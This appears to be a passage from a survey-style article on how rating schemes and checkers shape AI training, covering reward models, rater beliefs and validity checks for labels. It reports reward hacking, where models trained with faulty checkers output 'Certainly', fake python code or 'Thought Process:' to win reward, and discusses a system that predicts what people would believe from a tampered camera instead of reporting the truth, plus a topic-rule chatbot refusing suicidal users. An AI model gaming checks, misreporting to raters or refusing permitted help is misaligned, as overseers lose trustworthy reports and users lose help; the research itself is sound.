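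This part of the dispute is about how training shapes goals, which the experiments with digits don't test. Simplicia offers a more relevant case, in which researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand edge of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the right. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of training levels fixed the problem. Her opponent, Doomimir, asks whether anyone could have predicted that failure. A designer can add examples that distinguish two concepts only after realising that the existing examples don't.

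### Errors that a model can exploit

Recent experiments show what happens when a model is trained with a checker that makes systematic errors. The checkers are automatic rather than human, but training similarly rewards whatever they accept. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because they could calculate every answer, they could introduce one kind of marking error at a time and track the models' true accuracy.

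| Marking error | What happened |
|---|---|
| A moderate share of marks was random | The model learned more slowly but ended at a similar level |
| Correct answers in a common notation for formulas counted as wrong | The model dropped the notation, then learned normally |
| Wrong answers close to the right one counted as correct | Accuracy stopped improving too early |
| Any answer containing "Certainly" counted as correct | Accuracy stopped improving too early |
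| Any answer containing "python" counted as correct | Accuracy collapsed |

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports final accuracy of 85.6% with correct marking, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. The two errors had such different effects because a model could write "Certainly!" and still do the sum properly, but to use the word "python" it began writing imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary result.

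These outcomes depended more on how often the model already produced the wrongly rewarded pattern, and on how much extra reward the pattern earned, than on the error rate at the start of training. That error rate didn't predict the outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that accepting answers that missed in one direction could cause a collapse, while accepting misses in both directions, which makes the error rate strictly higher, only stopped the improvement early.

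These results suggest that a category that is too generous is usually more dangerous than one that is too strict. But strictness does little harm only if the model has another way to give a good answer. For example, a model that loses marks for one notation can use another and still get the sum right, but if it loses marks for admitting that it doesn't know an answer, it has no other honest reply.

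Gupta and Joshi describe a formula for the effect of random errors. If a checker wrongly accepts a share a of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share b of good ones, the useful signal is multiplied by 1 − a − b. When both shares equal e, this becomes 1 − 2e, which matches the formula for flipped preferences. In one experiment they review, a Qwen model trained with the marks reversed on 40% of questions still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct marks. However, a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the marks were reversed, although the formula predicts slower learning. The error rate that training can tolerate in practice can therefore be well below one half.

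Models also learn from errors that nobody introduced deliberately. Gupta and Joshi describe an LLM judge that tended to approve replies opening like reasoning. After training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

### What a rater believes about a reply

Developers can interpret ratings more carefully if they know which features of a reply raters can perceive. Each reply x has a list of features f(x), such as whether it names the right winner, and people give these features weights w. The reply's real value is w · f(x), the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. A rater has only a belief b(x) about the features, and so gives the rating w · b(x).

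In the following example, people value the right winner at +2 and an invented source at −3, but the rater has no category for invented sources and always acts as if no source were invented.

| Reply | Real value | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Right winner, no invented source | 2 | 2 |
| Right winner, invented source | −1 | 2 |
| Wrong winner, no invented source | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong winner, invented source | −3 | 0 |

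A model can learn the weight of +2 for the winner from the ratings. But weights of −3, 0 and +5 for invented sources fit the ratings equally well, because the rater's belief about sources is always zero. Even a million more ratings from the same rater wouldn't help determine which of these weights is correct.

The ambiguity in the ratings is the set of changes to the replies' real values that would leave every rating the same. In this example, the values of all replies with an invented source could rise or fall together by any amount. There is no ambiguity if every change to the weights that leaves all ratings the same also leaves all real values the same. In the notation above, any v with v · b(x) = 0 for every reply must also have v · f(x) = 0 for every reply.

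There are two ways to meet this condition here. The developer could show the rater the result of a source check for some replies. The rating of the second reply would then fall from 2 to −1, which would reveal the weight of −3. Or the AI system might never invent sources, in which case the missing weight would make no difference.

A vague suspicion that replies contain invented sources isn't enough if the project collects only comparisons. A rater who assumes that every reply has a 30% chance of containing one would take 0.9 points off all four. This deduction could show up in absolute scores, but it cancels out when the rater compares two replies.

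A developer who wrongly assumes that the rater sees everything would conclude that people don't mind invented sources. A developer who models the rater's beliefs would recognise that the ratings contain no evidence about whether people mind. This developer still wouldn't know how much weight people give to invented sources, but would know what to ask next.

In practice, nobody knows exactly what a rater believes. A developer could instead use a broader list of features that includes everything the rater might have in mind, perhaps drawn from the internal features of a large language model. The broader list would have to meet the same condition, and its additional unknown weights would generally require more varied ratings. It would also fail if the rater cared about something the language model didn't represent.

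### When the AI system makes distinctions that the rater doesn't

The rater in the example lacks one category, but an AI system with a much more detailed picture of the world might make thousands of distinctions that no rater makes. Its developers would still have to teach it to answer questions in human terms.

A comment on *and all the shoggoths merely players* summarises a 2015 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about two systems for labelling videos. One identifies what is in the video, and the other predicts which label a person would choose. Both would label a video of an apple correctly. But if a video offers viewers $100 to label it "apple", the offer should affect only the second system's label.

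Misleading evidence creates the same split without a bribe. Suppose people watch videos of a room and record whether it contains a cat, and an AI system learns to answer the same question. The system could translate its own representation of the room into the human category "cat in the room", or it could predict what a person would conclude from the video. The two methods give the same answer whenever the video is accurate. If someone tampers with the camera so that it shows a cat in an empty room, the first method gives "no cat", while the second gives "cat", as would the people watching. If that video entered the training data, its label would reward the wrong method.

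Training might favour prediction over translation even if all the videos were accurate. Translation requires a link between the system's own distinctions and the human categories, which could be very complicated, while prediction requires only an account of how people interpret videos. If that account is simpler than the link, a training method biased towards simple solutions may settle on it. It is uncertain whether the account would be simpler in a real system, so this is an argument that the problem is possible rather than evidence that it occurs.

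Even an honest translation loses information. Someone with no concept of bacteria can record that Alice is coughing but not that she has an infection, and will regard the timing of her illness as chance. This loss needn't be serious, since people care about bacteria mainly because of effects they recognise, such as the cough. A system that reported those effects truthfully might be good enough. Problems arise if the effects appear only after the rating, or if something corrupts the evidence people use to judge them.

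Developers could collect more evidence, for example from a second camera, but this helps only if the new evidence is harder to fake. They could also check whether answers change sensibly when the situation changes a little. Turning the camera slightly should still show a real cat, but it might expose a faked one. This check is hard to turn into a training rule because developers would have to know which changes count as small in the system's own model of the world.

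When the experts at NASA rated a chatbot, they mostly overlooked invented citations until a list prompted them to look. A model trained on ratings like their first ones could get full marks for citations that only look real, and the ratings would not train it to distinguish these from real ones.

### What one reward model learned

Researchers can check which features a trained reward model rewards. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) did this in *SEAL*, using Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 comparisons, in which raters had judged replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared two versions of a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Only the later version had trained on the Anthropic data.

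GPT-4 Turbo first marked each text for the presence or absence of 19 features. Two were targets that the designers wanted to reward, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, which the researchers call spoilers, included eloquence and a positive tone. Revel and colleagues then fitted this equation to the reward model's scores:

score = baseline for the prompt + sum of (coefficient × feature) + error

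Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, so a coefficient estimates how many points the feature adds when the other listed features stay the same. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier version to 2.09 in the later one, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on the comparisons thus moved the model in the intended direction, but the model still added some points for eloquence.

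The model's scores also contradicted many of the labels it had trained on. The table divides all the pairs by whether each version scored the human rater's chosen reply higher.

| Earlier version agreed with the rater | Later version agreed with the rater | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 48% | 86% |
| No | Yes | 26% | 74% |
| No | No | 18% | 34% |
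| Yes | No | 8% | 47% |

Agreement rose from 57% to 74%, so the trained model still preferred the reply that the rater had rejected in 26% of pairs. Revel and colleagues call this alignment resistance. The last column suggests that the problem lies partly in the labels, and not only in the model as the name implies. Where both versions of the model disagreed with the rater, GPT-4 Turbo usually did too. The rater may have misjudged those pairs or used a different standard of "harmless" from the models, or the models may share a mistake.

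A model could learn little from many of the pairs. In 73% of them, GPT-4 Turbo gave both replies the same marks for helpfulness and harmlessness, or otherwise had no preference. When the researchers read examples, they often couldn't tell the two replies apart either. The raters had to choose anyway, so some of these labels may record no real difference.

The researchers also had a language model reword a random 1% of the pairs. Among texts whose marks for helpfulness and harmlessness stayed the same, the reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. Making a rejected reply more positive raised the odds of a new disagreement by about 12%. The effect is small, but tone alone should not have changed which reply the reward model scored higher.

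The equation has the same weakness as the rater in the earlier example. If the reward model responds to a feature that isn't among the 19, the equation has no coefficient for it and may attribute its effect to a listed feature that often occurs with it. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that different language models sometimes mark the features differently, and that they had no systematic way to find every spoiler.

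### The same data under different schemes

The most direct way to measure a scheme's effect is to train on the same items twice with different labels. Movva and colleagues came close to this when they reversed the labels on 1,000 LMArena pairs and left the replies unchanged. The reversal greatly raised the reward model's score on a safety test.

*ModelCitizens* (2025) trained copies of one Llama model to detect toxic text about particular social groups, varying who supplied the labels. One copy learned from members of the group concerned, another from outsiders, and a third from the majority vote of both. All three beat the original model, and the copy trained on group members' labels did best. Combining the two kinds of rater had diluted a useful signal. But a project meant to predict outsiders' reactions could rank the three models differently.

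The wording of a scheme also affects models that receive it as an instruction. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) gave four language models either a short rubric or a detailed guideline and compared their scores with the same human ratings. An ordering of models under the rubric reversed under the guideline. A developer could therefore choose a different judge depending on the length of the instructions.

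*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) tested models with definitions that didn't match the task, such as a definition of hate speech for labelling general toxicity. Narrow definitions made the models mark 7% to 12% too few items, and broad ones made them mark 9% to 13% too many. Some mismatched definitions improved the results, perhaps because they were clearer. The models' stated confidence stayed between 84% and 91% whether or not the definition suited the task, so a developer could not have detected a wrong definition by watching for a drop in confidence.

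## How category schemes are tested

Raters can agree closely under an unsuitable rule. Suppose a guideline tells raters to mark a reply "harmful" whenever it mentions a weapon, a drug or suicide. Careful raters would agree on nearly every reply. They would mark a reply harmful if it gave a suicidal user a suicide hotline number, and harmless if it persuaded a pensioner to make a fraudulent investment. A kappa of 0.95 would show only that raters can recognise the three topics.

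Raters can also share a misreading that the guidelines don't require. If a guideline says that harmful replies "could hurt someone", and every rater takes this to mean physical injury, they will all mark a humiliating reply as harmless.

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Seven of the ten had calculated agreement between raters, and four said that high agreement doesn't mean the labels are correct. Researchers still felt they needed high agreement for others to accept their data. One described "a gap between what is publishable" and what researchers ought to be doing. An earlier review had counted 22 published measures of agreement, and researchers still dispute which one to use and what value is good enough.

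### Five sources of trouble and their remedies

Low agreement is also hard to act on because it can have several causes. Harvey and colleagues identify five sources of trouble and give a remedy for each. The examples here are invented.

| Source | Example with a "harmful" label | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A tired rater marks instructions for a bomb harmless | Retrain the rater, give feedback or remove the rater's labels |
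| Ambiguity | The guideline doesn't mention violence in fiction | Improve the instructions or refine the categories |
| Impossibility | The reply is "Yes, take both", and the rater can't see which pills the user asked about | Prepare the data differently or drop the item |
| Subjectivity | Raters' values lead them to judge a joke about religion differently | Improve the instructions or refine the categories |
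| Identity | A project that wants teenagers' reactions gets labels from a language model | Remove labels from the wrong kind of rater |

Harvey and colleagues cite research showing that project managers often treat all low-agreement labels as errors, and respond by rejecting the work of many raters and refusing to pay them. This can be unfair as well as useless, because widespread disagreement more often comes from unclear instructions or items, in which case new raters would disagree too. Harvey and colleagues suggest letting raters report that an item can't be labelled, which would help separate impossible items from ambiguous instructions.

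Like the counting rule, the topic rule doesn't fit any of the five sources well. Subjectivity comes closest, because it covers labels that depend on unstated assumptions, and the topic rule assumes that harm is a matter of topic. But Harvey and colleagues mean assumptions made by the rater, and the designer made this one. Refining the categories would fix the rule, but a team that refines them only when it sees signs of ambiguity or subjectivity would have no reason to do so.

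### Checks of reliability and validity

Harvey and colleagues therefore recommend a wider set of checks from the social sciences. The topic rule would pass only some of them.

In repeat rating, the same person judges the same replies again after a delay. If two raters disagree but each gives the same answer again, they probably have different standards. If each keeps changing their answer, the item may be unclear or the raters careless. Few of the researchers interviewed had tried this, and one said, "I don't know that that's ever been done". Nobody has established how long to wait. After a day, raters may remember their answers, and after several months they may understand the concept differently. Raters would easily pass this check with the topic rule, because whether a reply mentions a drug doesn't change over time.

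To check **face validity**, someone reads a sample of labelled replies to see whether the labels look right. Eight of the ten researchers did this, usually without recording the results. A reader who saw the crisis-line reply marked harmful would probably object. Fraud would be easier to miss. If 1% of the replies marked harmless were scams, a random sample of 50 would contain none about 61% of the time. A reader who shares the designer's assumptions might also see nothing wrong.

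To test content validity, the team checks whether the labels cover the whole target concept. It might list the kinds of harm it cares about, such as injury, fraud and humiliation, and compare the list with the guideline. The topic rule would fail because it leaves out fraud. One researcher asked people who knew the relevant theories to score each category for clarity, concision, practicality and fit with the theory. This check depends on the team's own idea of harm, so it can't find harms that nobody on the team has thought of. It also doesn't show how raters apply the guideline.

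To test **convergent validity**, the team compares its labels with other valid labels for a related concept, such as doctors' ratings of how dangerous a reply's medical advice is. Suitable labels are hard to find. One review of datasets about negation in language found that a third had no guidelines and the rest had incomplete or inconsistent ones. Labels from another project that also judged replies by topic would closely match the topic rule's labels but have the same fault.

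**Discriminant validity** requires that labels not closely track something unrelated to the target concept. Researchers studying several popular language-understanding datasets found that they could predict which worker had written an example, so the data reflected workers' personal habits as well as the intended skill. A team could similarly test how well a reply's topic predicts its "harmful" label. Under the topic rule, topic would predict the label perfectly, which should worry the team. But a team has to suspect topic before it can test for it, and none of the ten researchers reported any check of this kind.

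**Predictive validity.** The labels should help predict something that matters, such as user complaints. Some of the researchers considered labels valid if they could be used to train an accurate model. That standard is circular if "accurate" means reproducing the labels, since a model could learn the topic rule almost perfectly. It also matters what the model is asked to predict. In a project on facial expressions, workers labelled emotions moment by moment, but the people running it judged the labels by whether a model could identify people who were generally sad. The model could succeed at that even if many of the momentary labels were wrong.

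**Consequential validity** concerns how using the labels affects people. Harvey and colleagues discuss it as a question for critical social research rather than as a routine check. A chatbot trained on the topic rule might refuse to talk to suicidal users, which would be a strong reason to abandon the rule. But such evidence may arrive only after the chatbot has hurt someone. Bad results also don't prove that a label is wrong, because a company can make a bad decision with accurate labels.

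### Unclear criteria and overlapping categories

Most of these checks judge a label as a whole, so a team may learn that something is wrong without learning which part to fix. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) split each category into yes/no criteria and examine the answers before anyone creates gold labels. They want to distinguish criteria that raters can't apply consistently from categories that overlap because they fit the same item.

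One study used sentences from commercial documents rather than AI outputs. Experts had defined three reasons why a sentence might persuade a buyer: performance and efficiency, user experience and brand value, and obligation and safety. Sentences with no persuasive value formed a fourth category. The experts wrote three criteria for each reason, and five language models applied all nine criteria to 4,699 sentences.

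Rair and colleagues first examined each criterion separately, using only sentences for which at least one model had answered yes. Otherwise a rare criterion would look clear because all the models marked it absent from most sentences. They then counted how the five votes divided. The table shows four of the nine criteria.

| Criterion | Sentences with at least one yes | Votes split 3–2 either way | Votes split 4–1 either way | All five yes |
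|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived quality | 1,130 | 23.3% | 31.9% | 44.9% |
| Risk prevention | 662 | 27.8% | 36.9% | 35.3% |
| Brand reputation | 826 | 34.0% | 52.3% | 13.7% |
| Mandatory requirement | 482 | 38.2% | 41.7% | 20.1% |

The models often agreed about perceived quality, perhaps because writers signal it with words such as "premium". They had more trouble with mandatory requirements. Rair and colleagues suggest that the criterion was incomplete, since "mandatory" could mean required by law, by contract or for the work to function. A more precise definition might fix this.

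The next step was to look for sentences that met criteria from more than one category. Of the 1,951 sentences with at least one active category, 870 (44.6%) had two or three. For example, "This runs 10× faster and feels intuitive" contains claims about both performance and user experience. Raters could agree on both claims and still choose different categories. The project would need to give raters a rule for choosing between categories or let them record several, because clearer definitions of speed and intuitiveness wouldn't help.

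Rair and colleagues also measured overlap between criteria in both directions. Suppose 100 sentences meet criterion A, 600 meet criterion B and 90 meet both. Then 90% of the sentences that meet A also meet B, but only 15% of those that meet B also meet A. In practice, A is nearly a special case of B, and raters using a scheme that treats them as alternatives will often have to choose between a general description and a specific one.

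The 44.6% figure depends on a lenient rule under which a yes from one model makes a category active. If four models found only a performance claim in a sentence and the fifth found only a brand claim, the sentence would count as overlapping even though no model had found both. Rair and colleagues report that the main patterns of overlap persisted when they required more votes.

Five procurement experts also chose one category for each of 389 sentences. Their choices split between performance and user experience on 37.5% of the sentences with an active category, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% for the other two pairs. The models' answers overlapped most for the same pair, at 83.8%. This supports the method, but there were only three pairs to rank, and the models put the other two in the opposite order from the experts. The 83.8% is also hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 44.6% if both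 are shares of sentences with an active category. It would make more sense as a share of the overlapping sentences alone. The experts didn't answer the nine criteria, so the study has no direct human test of which criteria are unclear.

The method can't show whether a close vote comes from poor wording or reasonable disagreement, although collecting response sets might help. It also can't find a missing criterion or a claim that all five models overlooked. The topic rule would do very well because raters would almost always agree on each of its three criteria: whether a reply mentions a weapon, a drug or suicide.

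### Whether a task has one shared answer

A project that finds consistent disagreement has to decide whether some raters are wrong or whether each has a defensible answer. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, address this by treating a label as a measurement that contains error, much as a survey researcher treats a person's estimate of how much television they watch. If an item has one shared answer, they describe the label as follows:

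label = shared answer + item difficulty + rater's tendency + momentary error

This formula describes an underlying leaning towards one answer, and another formula converts that leaning into the probability of recording each label. If raters can have different right answers, Chew and colleagues add a deviation for each rater to the shared answer.

Suppose two people judge whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, once today and once next month. If one says yes both times, the other says no both times, and both stand by their answers, they have different personal standards. A rater who considers sarcasm offensive but regularly fails to notice it is making errors by their own standard. A rater who gives an unusual answer once, after a bad night's sleep, has made a momentary error.

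A project needs more than one label per person to separate these causes. Chew and colleagues used VariErr, a dataset in which four people judged whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer. Two months later, the same people reviewed the pooled labels and explanations under blind conditions and marked which ones they accepted.

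Chew and colleagues then modelled the chance that a reviewer would accept a label:

log-odds of acceptance = average + labeller + reviewer + item + labeller–reviewer pair

The last term captures pairs of people who accept each other's reasoning more or less often than their general habits would predict. The table shows each source's share of the variation that the model attributed to the four sources.

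| Source of variation | Variance | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 1.16 | 49% |
| Item | 0.94 | 40% |
| Labeller–reviewer pair | 0.23 | 10% |
| Labeller | 0.02 | 1% |

An average reviewer accepted an average label about 90% of the time. Under the same model, a reviewer one standard deviation stricter would accept it about 76% of the time, and a reviewer one standard deviation more lenient would accept it about 97% of the time. Chew and colleagues conclude that personal answers describe the task better than one shared answer.

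The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. By the paper's own description, a task with personal answers should have much more variation from labellers and pairs than from items, but in VariErr items contributed nearly four times as much as those two combined. Most of the support comes from differences between reviewers, and a strict reviewer might demand better explanations rather than hold a different view of the right answer. With only four reviewers, one unusual person could have a large effect. In four of the 16 pairs, people reviewed their own labels, which would add to the variation between pairs if people favour their own reasoning.

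Another result more directly supports the view that raters give personal answers. Chew and colleagues counted errors in two ways, as departures from the consensus and as labels that the same rater later rejected. Compared with unambiguous items, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a departure from the consensus, but only 0.68 times the odds of a rater rejecting their own label. Raters thus tended to stand by their answers on the items that divided the group. But the ninefold figure partly results from the study's method, because the researchers used the raters' labels to identify ambiguous items.

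Chew and colleagues say their method provides evidence, but not proof, that different answers are valid. Two raters may approve each other's labels because they rely on the same shortcut or had the same training. A misreading shared by all raters is even harder to detect, because the model divides up variation and a shared misreading produces none. For example, if all raters followed the topic rule, they would accept one another's labels, and the task would seem to have one shared answer.

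Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to make a similar separation when language models do the rating. Two people who had no part in setting the gold labels receive the same instructions as the model. Their errors then serve as an estimate of how ambiguous the task is. On an ordered scale, Xu and colleagues count misses of one level separately from larger misses, which more often indicate a misunderstanding of the concept. For each kind of miss, they use this formula:

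errors due to the task = model's error rate × people's error rate / (people's error rate + model's error rate)

If people and the model each miss by one level on 20% of items, the formula attributes 10 percentage points of the model's errors to the task. If a worse model misses on 60%, the formula attributes 15 points to the task, although the task is no more ambiguous. The formula compares only error rates, so it gives the same result even if people and the model make their mistakes on entirely different items. It also treats the gold labels as correct, so if an unsuitable rule produced them, a sensible answer counts as an error.

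### Whether raters can use a rating scale

A five-point scale gives more information than a yes/no question only if raters can tell its points apart. Psychologists and education researchers test this with Rasch models, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch developed for school tests. A Rasch model can place items, questions and raters on a single line, so a team can check whether the scale works as intended.

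Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, applied this approach to hate speech. About 10,000 workers in the United States answered ten questions about social media comments, covering matters such as respect, insults, dehumanisation and calls for violence. There were 50,000 comments in all. The model predicts the odds that a rater will choose a given answer rather than the one below it:

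log-odds of the higher answer = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's severity − step's difficulty

A question is "difficult" if only very hateful comments satisfy it. The question about genocide had a difficulty of 3.11, and the question about whether the comment was hate speech had a difficulty of 0.86. If the step's difficulty is set to zero, as it can be for a yes/no question, a comment with a hatefulness of 2 would have a 76% chance of a yes from an average rater on the hate speech question, but only 25% on the genocide question. "Severity" has an unusual meaning here, because a more severe rater needs more evidence before choosing a hateful answer. If the rater's severity were 1 instead of 0, the 76% would fall to 53%.

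Because the model estimates each rater's severity, raters can differ in strictness as long as each is consistent. The model also lets a team find and remove raters who answer erratically.

Kennedy and colleagues found two weaknesses in their scheme. On several questions, raters struggled to tell neighbouring answers apart, probably because options such as "agree" and "strongly agree" are vague. The researchers therefore merged some answers. They had also defined eight levels of speech, from support for a group to calls for genocide, and chosen ten example comments for each. Average scores rose with hatefulness, but hostility scored close to dehumanisation, and violence close to genocide. Each example had between 500 and 1,200 ratings, so too few ratings is unlikely to be the reason the scores were so close. The researchers considered merging each pair of levels too.

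Merging might still be a mistake. The model treats two comments with the same score as equally hateful, but they may be hateful in different ways. A threat against one person and a call to exterminate a people may require different responses from a moderator, and a single scale can't represent that difference.

All ten questions fitted the Rasch model reasonably well. By then the researchers had run the analysis four times, removing more raters and merging answers, so some of the good fit came from this cleaning. Good fit is also weak evidence that the questions measure hate speech, because ten questions that all measured rudeness could fit the model perfectly.

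The model also cannot detect a bias that nearly all raters share. If most raters find a particular dialect disrespectful, the model will raise the scores of comments in that dialect rather than adjust for lenient or severe raters. Kennedy and colleagues planned to check whether any question worked differently for some kinds of comment than for others with the same overall score. That check could reveal a dialect problem in the question about respect, but it would miss a bias that affected all ten questions equally, because the overall score would rise too.

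### Asking raters what they meant

These statistical methods analyze recorded answers, so a team can only guess why raters gave them. Survey researchers have a more direct method, the cognitive interview, in which people explain how they understood a question while they answer it or soon afterwards. A team could ask a rater what "harmful" meant for a particular reply and whom the rater imagined reading it. The interviews might show that one rater pictured a child and another an adult, which the team could not learn from their labels alone.

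Asking raters to write down their reasons is a way to test a scheme with less effort. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) describes a project in which nine full-time raters in Hyderabad judged whether source documents supported what language models had written. In a pilot, the raters justified their answers in writing. The researchers used these justifications to work out how raters had reached their ratings, then gave them feedback and changed the instructions to emphasise points that had often caused errors. Raters also collected cases they found hard to judge.

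The project shows how a team's attitude affects what it learns. Researchers who assume that their categories are sound will read an unexpected justification as a rater's error and write a firmer instruction, when it could be evidence that the category is wrong. A rater who writes "I marked this harmful because it mentions suicide, but it would probably help the user" has applied the topic rule correctly and identified its fault. *From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues) argues for treating raters as a source of insight into the material, as qualitative researchers do, rather than dismissing their disagreements as noise.

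Raters don't always know why they chose an answer, and may invent a plausible reason when asked, especially if they had no settled opinion. Asking for reasons can also change the ratings, because a person who expects to defend an answer may think harder about it. And raters can't report something they never noticed, such as an invented citation.

### Faults in the written criteria

A team can also look for faults in the scheme itself before anyone uses it. In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) did this for rubrics, which are lists of written criteria that an LLM judge typically uses to score a reply. Most of the researchers work at Snorkel AI, which sells training data and evaluation services.

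Three experts examined 85 rubrics from five sources, some written by people and others generated by language models. They described the faults in their own words, and GPT-5.2 turned the first descriptions into a draft list. The experts then revised the list over four rounds, until they found no new kinds of fault. The table shows the eight resulting kinds and the share of rubrics in each group that had each one.

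| Fault | What is wrong with the rubric | Written by people | Generated by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | It uses words such as "engaging" without saying what counts | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | It bundles requirements, so a reply can't earn partial credit | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Ungrounded | It requires a fact check without supplying the facts or setting limits | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | It grades the wrong thing or is needlessly strict | 63.2% | 20.0% |
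| Missing criteria | It leaves out something that a good reply needs | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Redundant criteria | It scores the same thing more than once | 26.3% | 23.3% |
| Low signal | It gives good and bad replies similar scores | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Hackable | It lets a reply earn top marks without being any better | 0.0% | 13.3% |

The percentages match groups of 19 and 30 rubrics, so the comparison is rough. The 13.3% for "hackable", for example, would be four rubrics.

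The "misaligned or rigid" category, which includes the kind of fault in the topic rule, was common in rubrics written by people, but it combines two faults. A rubric that asks for exactly five examples when four would do is too strict, while one that rewards length when the user wants accuracy has the wrong aim. The 63.2% therefore doesn't show how many rubrics had the wrong aim. Judging whether a rubric has the wrong aim also requires an opinion about what the right aim is, and experts agreed least often on this category, at 80% compared with an average of 87% across all eight.

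Qi and colleagues also tested whether software could find the faults. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged rubrics that have the fault with the share of faulty rubrics that the software finds. A perfect score is 1. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 for subjective wording, 0.75 for misaligned or rigid rubrics and 0 for hackable ones, meaning it correctly identified none of the hackable rubrics. The best of the other automatic methods scored 0.40 on that fault.

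Even the score of 0.86 is less impressive than it looks, because subjective wording is so common. If about 73% of the test rubrics had this fault, as in the two groups combined, a program that flagged every rubric would score about 0.85. For methods that needed a cut-off, the researchers also chose the cut-off that scored best on the test rubrics, which tends to inflate scores.

Rubrics with more of the listed faults tend to perform slightly worse. For two of the sources, Qi and colleagues checked whether an LLM judge using each rubric preferred the same reply as people did. Rubrics had an average of 3.66 faults where the judge and people disagreed and 3.15 where they agreed. The correlation was 0.16, so the number of faults accounts for less than 3% of the variation. Counting faults may be too crude, since one criterion with the wrong aim could do more damage than several vague words. Qi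 and colleagues did not measure how much harm each fault causes in training, or whether correcting it produces a better model.

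## How category schemes are revised

Teams usually look for faults in a scheme by running a pilot, in which several people rate the same small batch of items, compare their answers and discuss the differences. The team then rewrites the guideline, and the raters try again until they agree well enough. Raters who join later practise on items that already have gold labels. If they do badly, the team can retrain them, but Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, consider it better to clarify the guideline.

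Revising a category scheme can take months. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mentions literature scholars who spent two semesters on a guideline for finding acts of God in novels. In another project, three experts on Chinese government policy each labelled about 500 paragraphs a week for three months, comparing disagreements and revising the rules as they went.

Wan and colleagues describe a project in which people first labelled 100 tweets as ironic or not ironic, with a kappa of 0.37. After a discussion, the researchers refined the definition of irony and added the label "ambiguous". Two experts then labelled the full dataset with a kappa of 0.92. The new definition probably helped, but the extra label also let the experts agree that a tweet was ambiguous.

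A pilot improves a scheme only if the team is willing to change it. For GuardZoo, the relabelled safety data in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, the researchers reviewed a pilot batch of 200 conversations and sent work with many errors back for correction. They then checked samples of new labels daily to prevent drift. These checks keep raters close to the guideline, but every departure from it counts as the rater's mistake.

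Kim and colleagues simulated the cycle with language models, which marked the names of diseases and other biomedical terms in research abstracts. Software compared the model's labels with gold labels on ten abstracts, found the most common kind of mistake and wrote a rule to prevent it. In one case, the model kept skipping conditions that appeared in lists of a patient's symptoms, so the software added a rule to label each one. If a revision brought no improvement, the software discarded it and stopped. The revised guidelines showed promise on 100 other abstracts, although Kim and colleagues still see substantial room for improvement. The process can't fix a rule for a case that doesn't appear in the ten abstracts.

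### Standards that change during rating

Raters often discover what they want from an AI system only by looking at its outputs. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They asked nine people who build products with language models to grade a model's outputs with a thumbs up or down, while software suggested criteria and automatic checks. The model's task was to pick out well-known people and things mentioned in tweets.

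As the participants graded, they redefined some criteria and added others. Several realised they needed to change earlier grades. One participant who graded before choosing any criteria found "some rules that aren't included in the prompt". Another, who had chosen criteria first, thought the software should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing any.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among 12 practitioners who used a language model to score patients, essays, products or job applicants. One asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" The researchers then built a tool that lets users save their own scores for selected items and see how closely each revision matches them. This helps only while users stand by the saved scores, so users whose standards have changed need to review those scores too.

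A rater can change an answer without changing their criteria. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average score rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the rise could have been due to chance. Individual scores varied so much that only a change of more than about 4.4 points would be good evidence that a person's opinion had changed. The researchers gave qualities such as originality and clarity about the same importance both times. Despite the paper's title, this looks more like inconsistent scoring than a change in criteria.

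After a rule changes, a team can have raters redo some early items to tell whether labels changed because of the new rule or because the raters are inconsistent. If most of the changed labels are on items the new rule covers, the rule probably caused the changes. If they are spread evenly over all the items, the raters are probably just inconsistent.

### A five-step audit

Raters who discuss their work during a pilot can also settle on shared interpretations that nobody writes down. After several rounds of training, agreement within one political science team was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha. Among independent raters who had only the published guideline, it was about 0.43. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, cite this case as a reason to check the written rules before giving them to a language model, which can't draw on the team's conversations.

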